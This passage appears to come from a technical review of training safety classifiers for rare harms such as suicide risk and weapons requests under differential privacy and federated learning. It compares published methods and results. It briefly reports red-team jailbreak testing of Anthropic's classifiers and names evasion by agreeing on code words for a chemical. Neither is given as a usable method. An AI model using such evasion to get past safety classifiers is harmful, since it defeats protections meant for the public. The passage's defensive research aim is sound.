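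These defences also conflict with secure aggregation. To take a median, the server needs the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. A developer therefore has to choose between simple versions of the two.

### What the harmful-content studies measured

Leonidou and colleagues divided a collection of abusive and ordinary tweets among simulated clients. Fifty clients with 1,000 tweets each reached an AUC of about 83% after 20 rounds without differential privacy. Reducing the number of clients to ten, or the number of tweets per client to 100, only lowered the AUC to about 81%. Across five datasets of different kinds of misbehaviour, federated training scored between 9 and 18 points below central training, although some of the gap may be due to stopping after 20 rounds.

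They also varied how much of each client's data was harmful. At 10%, the model caught 50% of harmful tweets in the test set, and 82% of its flags were correct. At 50%, it caught 77%, but only 40% of its flags were correct. AUC rose from 74% to 83%, which looks like a clear benefit of more harmful examples.

It may be mostly a change of threshold. Since 8% of the test tweets were harmful, these figures imply false-positive rates of about 1% and 10%. The reported AUCs nearly equal the average of recall and the share of harmless tweets left unflagged, which is (50 + 99)/2 = 74.5 for one model and (77 + 90)/2 = 83.5 for the other. This suggests that the researchers calculated AUC from the models' yes-or-no answers instead of their scores. If the scores for harmful and harmless tweets follow bell curves of equal width, the model with 77% recall would catch only about 37% of harmful tweets at a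 false-positive rate of 1%, compared with the other model's 50%.

The same doubt applies to their results with client-level privacy, which used 628 clients with 100 tweets each. AUC was 85% without privacy, 80% at ε = 5 and 75% at ε = 3. It fell by about 20% at ε = 1.5, and training became unstable below that. A new threshold might have recovered part of the loss. In all these tests, each client held many harmful tweets, so dilution could not appear.

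In *Benchmarking Differential Privacy and Federated Learning for BERT Models*, Basu, Roy and colleagues (2021) use data closer to a severe harm, tweets about depression and sexual harassment. They split about 2,500 training tweets on depression and 2,900 on harassment among ten clients and tested four language models. Without noise, the models averaged 77% accuracy on depression when every client had a similar mix of tweets, and 73% when the mix differed. On harassment, the figures were 72% and 65%. This supports the idea that an uneven split lowers accuracy even without noise.

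The paper's results from private training are too erratic to interpret. On unevenly split depression tweets, BERT was 56% accurate at ε = 0.5, 65% at ε = 5 and 43% at ε = 15, although a higher ε means weaker privacy and should improve accuracy. For some results, the standard deviation across the three runs was more than 30 points.

Bin Zia and colleagues make the best case for federation. Their system, FedMod, lets Mastodon servers exchange models with others that discuss similar topics. They collected 219,577 posts from 50 servers, and an automatic tool labelled about 7.5% of them as harmful. Each server trained on only 128 labelled posts, perhaps ten of them harmful. The servers averaged a macro-F1 of 0.63 when working alone and 0.71 when each had two partners.

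F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for harmful posts and the F1 for harmless ones. A model that never flagged anything would score 0.96 on harmless posts and 0 on harmful ones, giving a macro-F1 of about 0.48. If F1 on harmless posts stayed near 0.96, the rise in macro-F1 from 0.63 to 0.71 means that F1 on harmful posts rose from about 0.30 to 0.46. This is a large improvement, but the detector is still weak. The experiments did not use differential privacy.

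Servers with different standards could still cooperate. When half of them labelled only severe posts as harmful, the others' scores fell by less than 3%. When a quarter used completely opposite labels, the remaining servers still did better together than alone, but they did worse together than alone when half used opposite labels.

De Souza Bueno Júnior and colleagues tested hate speech detection in Afrikaans and Russian, with eight clients that each held 50 sentences. When each client added its own noise at ε = 5, the F1 of ALBERT, a small language model, fell from 0.73 to 0.54, and that of a larger multilingual model from 0.85 to 0.33. With only 10 or 20 sentences per client, private training left ALBERT slightly worse than no training. The noise needed to hide one of a client's 50 sentences is large compared with what the model can learn from the other 49.

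| Study | Clients | Harmful share on each client | Measures | Recall on harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonidou and colleagues | 10 to 50 (628 with privacy) | 10% to 50% | Accuracy, AUC, F1 | Only without privacy |
| Basu and colleagues | 10 | Unknown | Accuracy | No |
| Bin Zia and colleagues | 50 servers | About 7% on average | Macro-F1 | No |
| De Souza Bueno Júnior and colleagues | 8 | 50% in the main tests | Accuracy, weighted F1 | No |

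None of the four gives a recall figure for a category missing from most clients' data. The argument that federated training dilutes the signal from rare harms therefore rests on arithmetic and on experiments with photographs.

### Methods for a long tail

Several methods try to correct the drift towards common classes. One of them, logit adjustment, adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to that class's score during training. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, this lowers the "harmful" score by about 6.9 points, so the model must learn to score harmful messages that much higher. The adjustment no longer applies when the model is in use.

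In federated learning, the developer must choose whether to use each phone's own label frequencies or the overall ones. If a phone with no harmful messages used its own, it would rule out "harmful" as an answer during training. It would then get every answer right without changing the model. This would stop the drift, but the model would learn nothing from that phone about what harmless messages look like. FedYoYo, a method proposed by Yan and colleagues, mixes the two sets of frequencies. It also trains the model to give a heavily altered picture the same answer as a lightly altered copy, if the model got the lightly altered one right.

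On the evenly balanced photographs, FedYoYo raised accuracy from 72% to 89%, almost as high as central training. In Lin and Wang's long-tailed comparison, it raised overall accuracy from 41% to 53% and had the highest accuracy on the rarest classes, 26% against 6% for plain averaging. The model still got about three in four of the rarest cases wrong.

Another method, FedIC, reached 23% accuracy on the rarest classes but lowered accuracy on the common ones from 61% to 35%. In a safety classifier, a similar trade-off would probably cause many false alarms.

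Starting from a pretrained model may help more, but fine-tuning can undo the benefit. In *Fine-Tuning Impairs the Balancedness of Foundation Models in Long-tailed Personalized Federated Learning*, Hou, Shang and colleagues (2026) used CLIP, a model that links pictures to descriptions. Before fine-tuning, CLIP was 67% accurate on a large photograph collection, both overall and on the rarest classes. A common method of federated fine-tuning raised overall accuracy to 70% but lowered accuracy on the rarest classes to 53%.

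Their remedy compares each training step with the direction that would keep the model's answers close to the original ones. If the step points against that direction, the client removes the opposing part. Accuracy on the rarest classes then stayed at 66%, and overall accuracy rose to 71%. The method preserved the model's existing ability to recognise rare classes but added little to it. A similar method could protect a language model's ability to recognise suicidal messages, but it would have nothing to preserve for a code word that was absent from the model's earlier training. It also makes sense for developers to test the original model on rare harms, because federated training may have made the model worse at recognising them.

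Some of these methods require clients to reveal more. Logit adjustment needs class frequencies, and a phone that reports one suicidal message reveals what the classifier was meant to keep private. Yan and colleagues suggest adding noise to the reports. The noise could be small relative to the total if each phone reports only whether it holds an example and secure aggregation reveals only the total. At ε = 1, the noise would typically be about 1.4, which hardly matters in a total of 80.

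More detailed reports are harder to keep private. *GTAFL* (2026), designed for medical images, trains several classifiers for different mixtures of common and rare classes. Each client sends the server its average gradient for every class, and the server uses these averages to retrain the classifiers. If a client has only one example of a class, the average is just that example's gradient. Lin and Wang describe combining long-tailed federated learning with differential privacy as an open problem.

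### Reaching examples that nobody could share

The example of 80,000 phones is close to the worst case for detecting a rare harm. Federated training looks much better when a few organisations each see the harm regularly. Suppose 20 crisis lines each have 50 labelled conversations about a rare form of abuse, and confidentiality rules forbid them to share the conversations. All 20 can take part in every round, so dilution nearly disappears, and trained staff can check the labels. Organisations that lawfully hold child-abuse images could train together in the same way without copying the images to one another.

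Organisations can't pool their data, so joint training should be compared with what each could train alone. FedMod suggests that partners help most when examples are scarce. Increasing the number of partners from two to ten raised the average score by about 4% when each server had 128 labelled posts, and by about 20% when each had 16.

Here it is more sensible for differential privacy to protect each caller than each crisis line, because hiding any one of 20 crisis lines would require so much noise that the model could learn little from the other 19. If every crisis line added enough noise to protect its own 50 callers, the total noise would be √20, or about 4.5, times as large as the noise from one line. With secure aggregation, the server would see only the sum, so each line could add just a share of the noise. Together, the shares would need to be only as large as the noise one line would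 have added alone, and they would protect all 1,000 callers as if their conversations were in one dataset, provided that the crisis lines trust each other to add their shares.

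## Changing the training algorithm

If a classifier trained with differential privacy misses a rare harm, its developer can change how it trains before looking for more examples. The usual remedies for scarce data increase each rare example's influence on the classifier. Differential privacy limits the influence of any one example, so some of these remedies use up the privacy budget and others have no effect.

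### Copying the rare examples

Oversampling repeats rare examples until the classes are equally large. If a developer has 500 harmful messages and 50,000 harmless ones, the enlarged training set contains each harmful message 100 times. Rosenblatt and colleagues prove that a training procedure with ε = 1 on the enlarged set guarantees the author of a harmful message only ε = 100.

That figure applies when δ is zero. With Gaussian noise and a δ of one in a million, 100 copies in a single noisy sum raise ε from 1 to about 400. The increase is smaller with DP-SGD, because a random batch rarely contains every copy of a message.

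To get back to ε = 1, the developer would have to add 100 times as much noise to that sum. The combined signal from the harmful messages is also 100 times as strong, so it stands out from the noise no better than before. The signal from the harmless messages hasn't grown, so it is 100 times weaker relative to the noise, and copying therefore evens out the classes mainly by making the model worse at classifying harmless messages.

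SMOTE is a more elaborate kind of oversampling that creates new examples instead of copying existing ones. It picks a rare example and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, then makes a new example somewhere between the two. One person's message can therefore influence every new example that used it as a neighbour.

SMOTE, which creates synthetic rare examples by interpolating between real ones, can greatly weaken a privacy guarantee. Rosenblatt and colleagues give an illustration in which each case has 25 measurements, and SMOTE chooses among five neighbours and doubles the size of the rare class. Training at ε = 1 then gives an overall guarantee of about ε = 213, where a higher ε means weaker privacy. A developer who wants an overall guarantee of ε = 1 has to train at about ε = 0.0047. The worst-case privacy loss grows exponentially with the number of measurements, up to a cap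 set by the number of rare examples. Language models describe a message with hundreds or thousands of measurements, so SMOTE is a poor choice for private text.

### Class weights and the clipping limit

A class weight multiplies the error on each example of a class, and therefore its gradient. Rosenblatt and colleagues show that class weights don't weaken the privacy guarantee of DP-SGD if the algorithm applies them before clipping, because clipping then limits the size of each weighted gradient.

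But clipping can also cancel the weight. Suppose a harmful message has a gradient of length 5 and the clipping limit is 1. Without a weight, clipping shortens the gradient to 1. A weight of 10 lengthens the gradient to 50, but clipping still shortens it to 1, so the model makes the same update. A weight helps only if the gradient starts below the limit. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's private digit model, the rare eights still had an average gradient length of 110 at the end of training, so a higher weight would not have changed the update from a typical eight.

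Giving the majority class less weight can still work. Suppose a batch has 10 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, all with gradients of length 5, and the gradients in each class point in the same direction. After clipping to a length of 1, the harmless gradients add up to a length of 1,000 and the harmful ones to 10. A weight of 0.01, applied before clipping, shortens each harmless gradient to 0.05, which is below the limit, so the harmless total falls to 50. The imbalance is then 5 to 1 instead of 100 to 1.

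This corrects the error in the training step's direction, which Esipova and colleagues found to be the main source of harm from clipping. It does not reduce the noise. The harmful messages still have a combined strength of 10, and the harmless ones now exceed the noise by a smaller margin.

The privacy proof also treats the weights as fixed. If the developer calculates them from the number of examples in each class, one person's label slightly changes the weight of everyone else's examples. Adding noise to the class counts fixes this and should use little of the privacy budget when the rare class has several hundred examples.

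If the algorithm applies weights after clipping, they always take effect, but the noise then has to grow with the largest weight. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) tested this on the handwritten digits with 500 eights. Accuracy fell by the same 15 points for eights and twos compared with ordinary training, but the model recognised fewer twos than with plain DP-SGD.

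### A clipping limit for each group

Xu and colleagues then proposed DPSGD-F, which gives each group its own clipping limit. Each training step works like this:

1. Draw a batch and compute a gradient for every example.
2. In each group, count the gradients that are longer than a base limit C₀ and those that aren't.
3. Add noise to these counts, so that they are private too.
4. Set each group's limit to C₀ × (1 + the share of the group's gradients above C₀ ÷ the share of the whole batch's gradients above C₀).
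5. Clip every gradient to its group's limit.
6. Add the gradients up, with enough noise to cover the largest limit, and update the model.

Suppose C₀ is 1, and 90% of the gradients for eights exceed it, compared with 45% in the whole batch. The limit for eights is then 1 × (1 + 90/45) = 3. If 40% of the gradients for twos exceed C₀, their limit is about 1.9. The noise is three times as large as it would be with a limit of 1, so long gradients from eights are no larger relative to the noise than before. But the eights gain influence relative to the twos.

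The private counts used only about 0.01 of the total ε of 6.55. These are the results on the digits:

| Training method | Eights recognised | Twos recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DP-SGD, limit 1 | 25% | 92% | 88% |
| DP-SGD, limit 3 | 73% | 97% | 95% |
| DP-SGD, limit 5 | 82% | 98% | 96% |
| Weights after clipping | 78% | 84% | 84% |
| DPSGD-F | 89% | 96% | 96% |

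DPSGD-F did best on eights, but most of the improvement over the first DP-SGD model didn't require separate limits. The largest limit in DPSGD-F was close to 3, and using 3 for every digit raised accuracy on eights from 25% to 73%. With these settings, a higher limit lengthens the training steps, much as a higher learning rate would. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reached 77% with a limit of 1 and a similar ε, which also suggests the first model was poorly tuned. The fairer estimate of the gain from separate limits is 7 to 16 points, and comparing against a uniform limit above 5 might have lowered it further.

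The noise added to the counts is another reason for doubt. It had a standard deviation of 8, while an average batch contained only two or three images of the digit 8. An estimate of how many of their gradients exceed the limit should be almost pure noise, so it is surprising that the method worked as well as it did. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) could not get good overall performance from DPSGD-F on three image datasets.

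DPSGD-F has an advantage over weighting by group size, because small groups don't always lose the most accuracy. In a US census dataset, men outnumbered women two to one, but DP-SGD reduced accuracy by 7.4 points for men, whose gradients were longer, and 2.8 for women. Weighting by group size changed nothing, while DPSGD-F cut the losses to 2.9 points for men and 1.6 for women.

A newer method in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) also sets a limit for each group, but aims to give groups similar levels of privacy risk. It lowers the limit for groups that contribute more to the total gradient and raises it for those that contribute less. It also has to use some of the privacy budget to estimate group statistics and add enough noise for the largest limit.

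### Clipping without group labels

Both methods need a group label for every training example. Adaptive clipping avoids this by using one limit for all examples and changing it during training. After each step, the algorithm makes a noisy count of the gradients that are well above the limit. It raises the limit if their share is above a target and lowers it if the share is below.

This can go badly for a rare class. As the model learns the common examples, their gradients shrink and the limit shrinks with them, until clipping removes nearly everything from the rare examples' gradients. Zhao and colleagues add a floor that the limit can't fall below. They tested it on the digits with about 600 eights, using a larger network trained from scratch. The figures are accuracy on the worst-recognised digit, averaged over ten runs:

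| Clipping method | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 4% | 47% | 60% |
| Adaptive, no floor | 5% | 49% | 46% |
| Automatic (gives gradients nearly equal length) | 9% | 20% | 28% |
| Adaptive with a floor | 11% | 69% | 72% |

The floor looks useful at ε = 2 and above, but the runs varied widely. At ε = 2, it scored 22 points higher than a fixed limit, with a standard error of about 16. At ε = 1, every method failed on the worst digit even though overall performance was fairly good.

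A floor is another setting to tune, and tuning uses some of the privacy budget. Zhao and colleagues found that an untuned floor of 0.1 kept much of the benefit, with 63% accuracy on the worst digit at ε = 2 and 64% at ε = 4.

### Larger batches and a different optimiser

When Zhao and colleagues tuned the batch size for adaptive clipping on these digits, the best values averaged about 15,000 images, more than a quarter of the training set. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had mostly used 256. Larger batches need more noise to keep the same ε, which cancels much of the benefit. But a batch of 15,000 contains roughly 150 eights, and that would make the group counts in DPSGD-F far more reliable.

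The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, can also affect how well a model learns rare classes. Changing it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee as long as the new optimiser uses only the noisy gradients. Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each parameter's change by an estimate of how large that parameter's gradients usually are. Privacy noise inflates this estimate, which can make the changes for rare classes too small. A version called DP-AdamBC subtracts the part of the estimate that is due to noise.

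*On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (2025) compares the private version of Adam with DP-AdamBC on artificial data with many rare classes. With less noise, the two learned the rare classes about equally well, so DP-AdamBC's correction seems to matter mainly when privacy is strict. These tests used a simple linear model and measured accuracy on the training data, so they are only a reason to try DP-AdamBC on a real classifier.

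### Drawing rare examples more often

Importance sampling keeps one copy of each example but puts rare ones into batches more often. In DP-IS-SGD, a method by Kulynych and colleagues, an example's chance of entering a batch is inversely proportional to the size of its group.

In the earlier example of 500 harmful and 50,000 harmless messages, suppose each batch has about 505 messages. Ordinary sampling gives every message a 1% chance of being picked, so a batch has about five harmful messages. Importance sampling gives harmful messages a 50% chance and harmless ones 0.5%, so a batch has about 250 of each.

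Random sampling normally strengthens the privacy guarantee, because an attacker can't tell whether a given message was in a given batch. A message with a 50% chance of being sampled gets much less protection. Kulynych and colleagues prove that the guarantee is the same as if every message had the highest sampling chance in the dataset. In this example, keeping the same ε would require tens of times as much noise, which would cancel much of the gain.

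The method was tested on photographs of celebrities. The task was to tell whether someone was blond, and the rare group was blond men, who appeared in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

| Correctly classified | Blond men | Other men | Blond women | Other women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42% | 100% | 80% | 97% |
| Ordinary training with importance sampling | 38% | 99% | 83% | 96% |
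| DP-SGD | 29% | 100% | 74% | 98% |
| DP-IS-SGD | 85% | 92% | 92% | 91% |

Importance sampling helped only when combined with differential privacy. Networks trained without differential privacy correctly classified at least 99% of the blond men in the training data, so they had little left to learn from seeing those images more often, but they did badly on new ones. Differential privacy limits memorisation, and DP-IS-SGD correctly classified 96% of the blond men in its training data and 85% of new ones.

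Kulynych and colleagues also prove that, on average, a private model's accuracy on its training examples can't differ from its accuracy on new ones by more than

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

This is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 46 at ε = 1. The guarantee is weak at the usual values of ε, but the gaps in the experiment were only about 11 or 12 points for blond men. If a private classifier misses a harm in testing, it will often miss it in its own training data too. A developer can therefore look for the problem there first, though this uses some of the privacy budget.

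For a safety classifier, the result is less impressive than the rise from 29% to 85% suggests, because DP-IS-SGD also labelled 8% of non-blond men as blond. In the test set, that is about 600 false alarms for 153 correct detections, or a precision of 20% among men.

Much of the change may come from a lower threshold. If the scores of blond and non-blond women follow bell curves of equal width, finding 74% of blond women at a 2% false-positive rate reflects almost the same ability to rank them above non-blond women as finding 92% at 9%. The men's figures also fit an unchanged ranking ability if DP-SGD's false-positive rate for them was about 0.1%, which would round to the reported zero. A developer might have achieved something similar by setting a separate threshold for each sex.

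Importance sampling causes more trouble when groups are very small. Kulynych and colleagues also sorted 550,000 wildlife photographs into 13 groups. The smallest group, protozoa, had 309 training images. Importance sampling made each of those images about 137 times as likely to enter a batch as under uniform sampling, compared with 29 times for the blond men. The gap between groups narrowed, but overall accuracy fell sharply.

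A test on the US census data, at ε of about 0.7, compared DP-IS-SGD with DPSGD-F using four groups defined by sex and income. The largest accuracy gap between groups was 85 percentage points with DP-SGD, 66 with DPSGD-F and 25 with DP-IS-SGD. Overall accuracy was 80%, 83% and 77%, respectively.

The test of DP-IS-SGD most similar to safety classification used online comments. DP-IS-SGD was 70% accurate on the worst-performing group, compared with 57% for ordinary training. However, the noise was at most a hundredth of the clipping limit, which is too little to give meaningful privacy, so the result is weak evidence about private detection of toxic comments.

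### Training for the worst-off group

A developer can also change the training objective. Ordinary training reduces the average error over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, reduces the average error of whichever group currently has the highest. It needs group labels during training but not when the classifier is in use. Identifying the group with the highest error uses private data, so a strict privacy guarantee has to cover that step too.

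*The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2024) tests this on five datasets. With the usual training objective, strict privacy widened the gap between the best and worst groups on all five. With Group DRO, it narrowed the gap on four:

| Dataset | Gap without privacy | Gap at ε of about 1 | Score without privacy | Score at ε of about 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities' hair colour | 51 points | 6 points | 95% | 87% |
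| Blog topics | 7.8 points | 7.7 points | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| UK product reviews | 3.0 points | 2.5 points | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| US product reviews | 3.6 points | 2.1 points | 0.90 | 0.34 |

(The score is accuracy for hair colour and F1 for the rest.) The fifth task was to use recordings of company calls to predict how much share prices would fluctuate, and the gap grew on that task.

The count of four out of five overstates the benefit, because the gap barely changed for blog topics and the model for US reviews had almost stopped working. Only the hair-colour result shows a large benefit, and the paper's explanation for it is similar to Kulynych and colleagues'. Without noise, a large network can fit every group's training examples so closely that focusing on the worst group achieves little, and adding noise prevents such a close fit.

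Even the hair-colour model would make a poor safety classifier. Its overall accuracy was 87%, and accuracy differed by no more than about 6 points between any two groups, so it must have labelled at least 7% of people without blond hair as blond. That would be far too many false alarms for a rare harm.

### Less noise at the start

*Steps Adaptive Decay DPSGD* (Huang and Xie, 2025) presents a method that changes the amount of noise during training and needs no group labels. Huang and Xie worked with 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven classes, most of them ordinary moles. They noticed that accuracy on the minority group rose quickly early in private training and more slowly later. Their method therefore starts with less noise and a higher clipping limit, then raises the noise and lowers the limit in stages. The best version had three stages, and the first had about two-thirds as much noise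 relative to the limit as the last.

At ε = 3, overall accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 78.5% for DP-SGD and 79.7% for an earlier method that also varies the noise. The gain over DP-SGD was about 1.4 points at both ε = 8 and ε = 16. Overall accuracy depends mostly on the common moles, but a chart in the paper also shows better results for the minority group than with the earlier method.

The privacy guarantee is weaker than one would expect from ε = 3, because δ was one in a thousand. A procedure that published each of the 10,015 images with that probability would satisfy the same δ and expose about ten of them. Huang and Xie also chose the schedule by trying different settings on the same dataset. The idea is easy to try, but there is little evidence for it so far.

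### A comparison on eight datasets

These studies used different data and privacy levels, so their remedies are hard to compare. Rosenblatt and colleagues tested four private approaches on the same eight datasets, which had 8.6 to 130 common cases for every rare one. The datasets were small, with 336 to 11,183 cases, of which about 30 to 400 were rare. They tested ε values from 0.05 to 5.

- One approach fitted a private statistical model to the data, drew a balanced artificial dataset from it and trained an ordinary classifier, XGBoost, on the result.
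- Private logistic regression added noise once, to the function that training minimises.
- Weighted private logistic regression did the same but gave common cases lower weights.
- A neural network, FTTransformer, trained with DP-SGD and class weights.

Their average ranks, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), were:

| Approach | AUC | F1 | Recall | Accuracy on the worse class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data and XGBoost | 1.45 | 1.45 | 2.26 | 1.45 |
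| Logistic regression | 2.77 | 2.62 | 2.20 | 2.89 |
| Weighted logistic regression | 3.19 | 2.65 | 2.11 | 2.59 |
| Weighted neural network | 2.89 | 3.58 | 3.70 | 3.37 |

Artificial data did best on seven of the eight measures that Rosenblatt and colleagues used. Weighted logistic regression had the best recall by a small margin, but its AUC rank was the worst of the four, which suggests that the weights made it flag more cases without ranking them any better. Its lead in recall might disappear at a fixed false-positive rate.

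The weighted neural network came last on every measure except AUC. In a separate demonstration with 1,000 artificial cases, a tenth of them positive, it labelled every case negative at ε = 1. These results are a reason for caution about training a neural network privately on a few dozen rare cases. They are weaker evidence about a large pretrained language model with thousands of examples, because Rosenblatt and colleagues' network had to learn everything from the private data, and they left the private models untuned to avoid hidden privacy loss.

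The number of rare examples seemed to matter more than the ratio of common to rare ones. The artificial-data approach worked best at low ε on the two datasets with the largest number of rare cases, even though one of them had 42 common cases for each rare one. This fits the earlier formula for a classifier with a single threshold.

Rosenblatt and colleagues also considered bagging, which trains many models on random subsets of the data and combines their predictions by vote. An earlier paper had suggested that choosing the subsets at random protects privacy by itself. They prove that, for a suitably small δ, this works only if ε is at most 1/n for n training examples, which is too strict for the models to learn anything useful. Training each model privately doesn't solve the problem, because the models have to share the privacy budget and each trains on even fewer rare cases.

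Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend artificial data when each case has few measurements, and weighted logistic regression when it has many. All eight of their datasets had at most 32 measurements per case, and text needs far more. For a safety classifier, the closest equivalent to weighted logistic regression is a small weighted classifier that uses a pretrained language model's representation of each message. Nobody seems to have tested this on a severe harm.

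### Knowing the rare harm in advance

Most of these remedies require the developer to know which training examples belong to the rare category. This is true of oversampling, SMOTE, class weights, group-specific clipping, importance sampling and Group DRO. A floor on the clipping limit, larger batches, a corrected optimiser and less noise at the start do not require this information.

The label "harmful" may not be specific enough. Suppose 470 of the 500 harmful messages are plainly worded and 30 are disguised. If the developer draws harmful messages 50 times as often, 94% of the extra draws go to plainly worded ones, which the model could probably have learned anyway. To favour the disguised messages, someone first has to identify them, usually by reading them.

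Even with that label, 30 messages may be too few. Importance sampling with three equal groups would need about 168 disguised messages in each batch of 505, but only 30 exist. The developer could include all 30 in every batch, but would then lose the extra privacy that random sampling provides.

If nobody has recognised a kind of harm in the training data, only remedies that need no labels can help the model learn it. Their measured gains are smaller or less certain than those of methods that use labels, and come from tests on classes whose examples resemble each other.

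## Changing the training data

A better training algorithm can help the classifier learn more from the private examples, but it can't add information they don't contain. A developer can also reduce how much the classifier has to learn from those examples by starting from a model trained on public text or by training on examples that aren't anyone's real messages.

### Pretraining on public text

A language model trained on a large public text dataset probably represents two suicidal messages as similar even if they share few words. A classifier built on this representation mainly has to learn which part of it counts as harmful.

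After pretraining, the model needs fewer private examples of a rare class, because their gradients point in more similar directions. In the earlier rough guide, the signal from a rare class is proportional to a × k × ε, where k is the number of examples and a is the share of each clipped gradient's length that they have in common. If pretraining raises a from 1% to 20%, to use illustrative figures, 25 examples give as strong a signal as 500 would without it. The updates can also be smaller, because messages that the model already classifies correctly produce short gradients, and clipping removes little from those.

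The best evidence that this works under differential privacy is Berrada and colleagues' work on chest X-rays, which didn't test a rare harm. Cunningham and colleagues provide indirect support for text. Their probes only learn how to weight the main model's existing internal activations. On a fixed set of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), the probes seemed about as robust as small fine-tuned classifiers, so the model's representation must already separate a lot of harmful material from the rest. But they trained the probes without differential privacy, and probes trained with it might do worse.

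One objection is that public text can be sensitive too. People write about their own suicidal thoughts on open forums, and private fine-tuning does not protect those posts, because its guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. *SynBench* (2025) describes a related problem with experiments in which the model already saw the supposedly private test data during pretraining. The model may leak those data outside the guarantee, and the private method may look better than it is. A developer could start from a model like VaultGemma, which Google pretrained with differential privacy, but it might represent rare harms less well.

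Public text may also contain no examples of the harm. Pretraining can't teach a model a code word that only three people use. If a developer removes weapons material from the pretraining data to make the main model safer, a classifier built on that model may be worse at recognising weapons requests.

### Text written from a policy

Anthropic's weapons classifiers avoid most of the privacy problem because their training text comes from a written policy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first version of the method:

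1. Write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. Have a language model without the usual safety training write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies.
3. Remove any text in which the model refused.
4. Translate and paraphrase the rest, combine it with known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks.
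5. Fine-tune the classifier on the results and on a pool of harmless queries.

Contractors supplied the harmless queries, so training did not require users' conversations. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Testers attacked Cunningham and colleagues' later system for more than 1,700 hours, and none got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

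A policy is also fairly quick to change. To block fewer harmless biology questions in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution with advice from internal and external experts, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests, but didn't publish the share that the classifier missed.

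*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the method to two classifiers that anyone can download. The company Astroware AI trained them on about 1.2 million texts, generated from 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the company also generated harmless prompts with similar vocabulary, so that the classifiers would learn to detect intent instead of keywords. On seven English benchmarks, the smaller model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. It had a higher average F1 than every other open classifier in the comparison, including one more than 30 times its size.

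These rates are still far from good enough for a very rare harm. In a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, they would give about 90 correct flags and 43,000 false alarms. The false-positive rate may be lower in ordinary traffic, where fewer harmless messages resemble harmful ones, but it would have to be much lower.

The developers argue that most of the misses come from labeling errors in the benchmarks, one of which labels "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Correcting such labels reduced the miss rate to 3.1%. But they judged the labels by their own policy, and they rechecked only cases in which the model's label differed from the benchmark's, so they would not have found a harmful prompt that both had labeled safe.

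### Cases that nobody anticipated

A policy can cover a kind of behaviour without listing every instance of it. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up a code during a conversation, which doesn't require knowing the code words. This training wouldn't help the classifier detect a code set up elsewhere, as when three people have already agreed to call a chemical by the name of a board game.

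Attackers found disguises that the first generation of classifiers missed. In one round of testing, Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries. They then had the classifier read each reply together with the request that led to it, and testers found two weaknesses in 226,000 queries, about half the rate. They had reused the existing input classifier without special training for the new task, so any improvement came from the extra context, not from better training text. But with so few weaknesses, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

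A classifier can also learn unintended patterns from generated text. An early version of *HaloGuard 1.0* rated a Chinese sentence about nice weather as almost certainly harmful, because the developers had translated only the harmful examples. Adding translations of harmless examples only partly solved the problem. The smaller released model wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in a group of South Asian languages that includes Hindi and Tamil, and 62.7% in a Southeast Asian group that includes Thai and Vietnamese.

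However, synthetic text sometimes covers cases that human writers miss. *NodeSyn* (2026) compares three sets of queries about self-harm by how often a safety classifier flagged the resulting exchanges with language models. The classifier flagged 0.07% of exchanges that began with human-written queries, 0.19% of those that began with ordinary synthetic queries, and 0.56% of those that began with queries from NodeSyn's more structured method. These queries were for testing models, but a developer could generate training examples in a similar way.

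I would trust text written from a policy more for detecting weapons requests than for detecting suicide risk. A chemist can describe a forbidden process in advance, but the warning signs in a real crisis may be faint and spread over several conversations. Generated prompts also tend to be cleaner and more uniform than real ones, as *HaloGuard 1.0* notes, which makes a classifier look more accurate than it is.

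Published results for Anthropic's classifiers cover attacks by testers and refusals on real traffic, but not the share of real harmful conversations the classifiers catch. A developer can train on synthetic text and still test on real messages, as *Fence* (2026) does for classifiers that protect language-model applications. Its test set for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to take control of a model) had 467 safe and 114 unsafe queries, all real and labelled by people. However, *Fence* used 500 real user queries as the starting point for its synthetic training text. Such text can repeat details from the original queries, so it isn't necessarily private.

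Older evidence suggests that real and synthetic examples work best together. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) reports that an earlier OpenAI moderation system performed much better on rare content when it helped choose which examples people labeled. Adding carefully selected synthetic data improved its performance further.

### Private synthetic text

A developer who has private messages can use them to guide the generation of artificial ones. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, describe two common approaches. One is to fine-tune a language model on the private messages with DP-SGD and then have it write new messages. The other, private evolution, uses a public model without fine-tuning it:

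1. The model writes thousands of candidate messages.
2. Software finds the candidate closest in meaning to each private message and gives it one vote.
3. The developer adds noise to the vote counts.
4. The model writes variations on the candidates with the most votes, and the process repeats.

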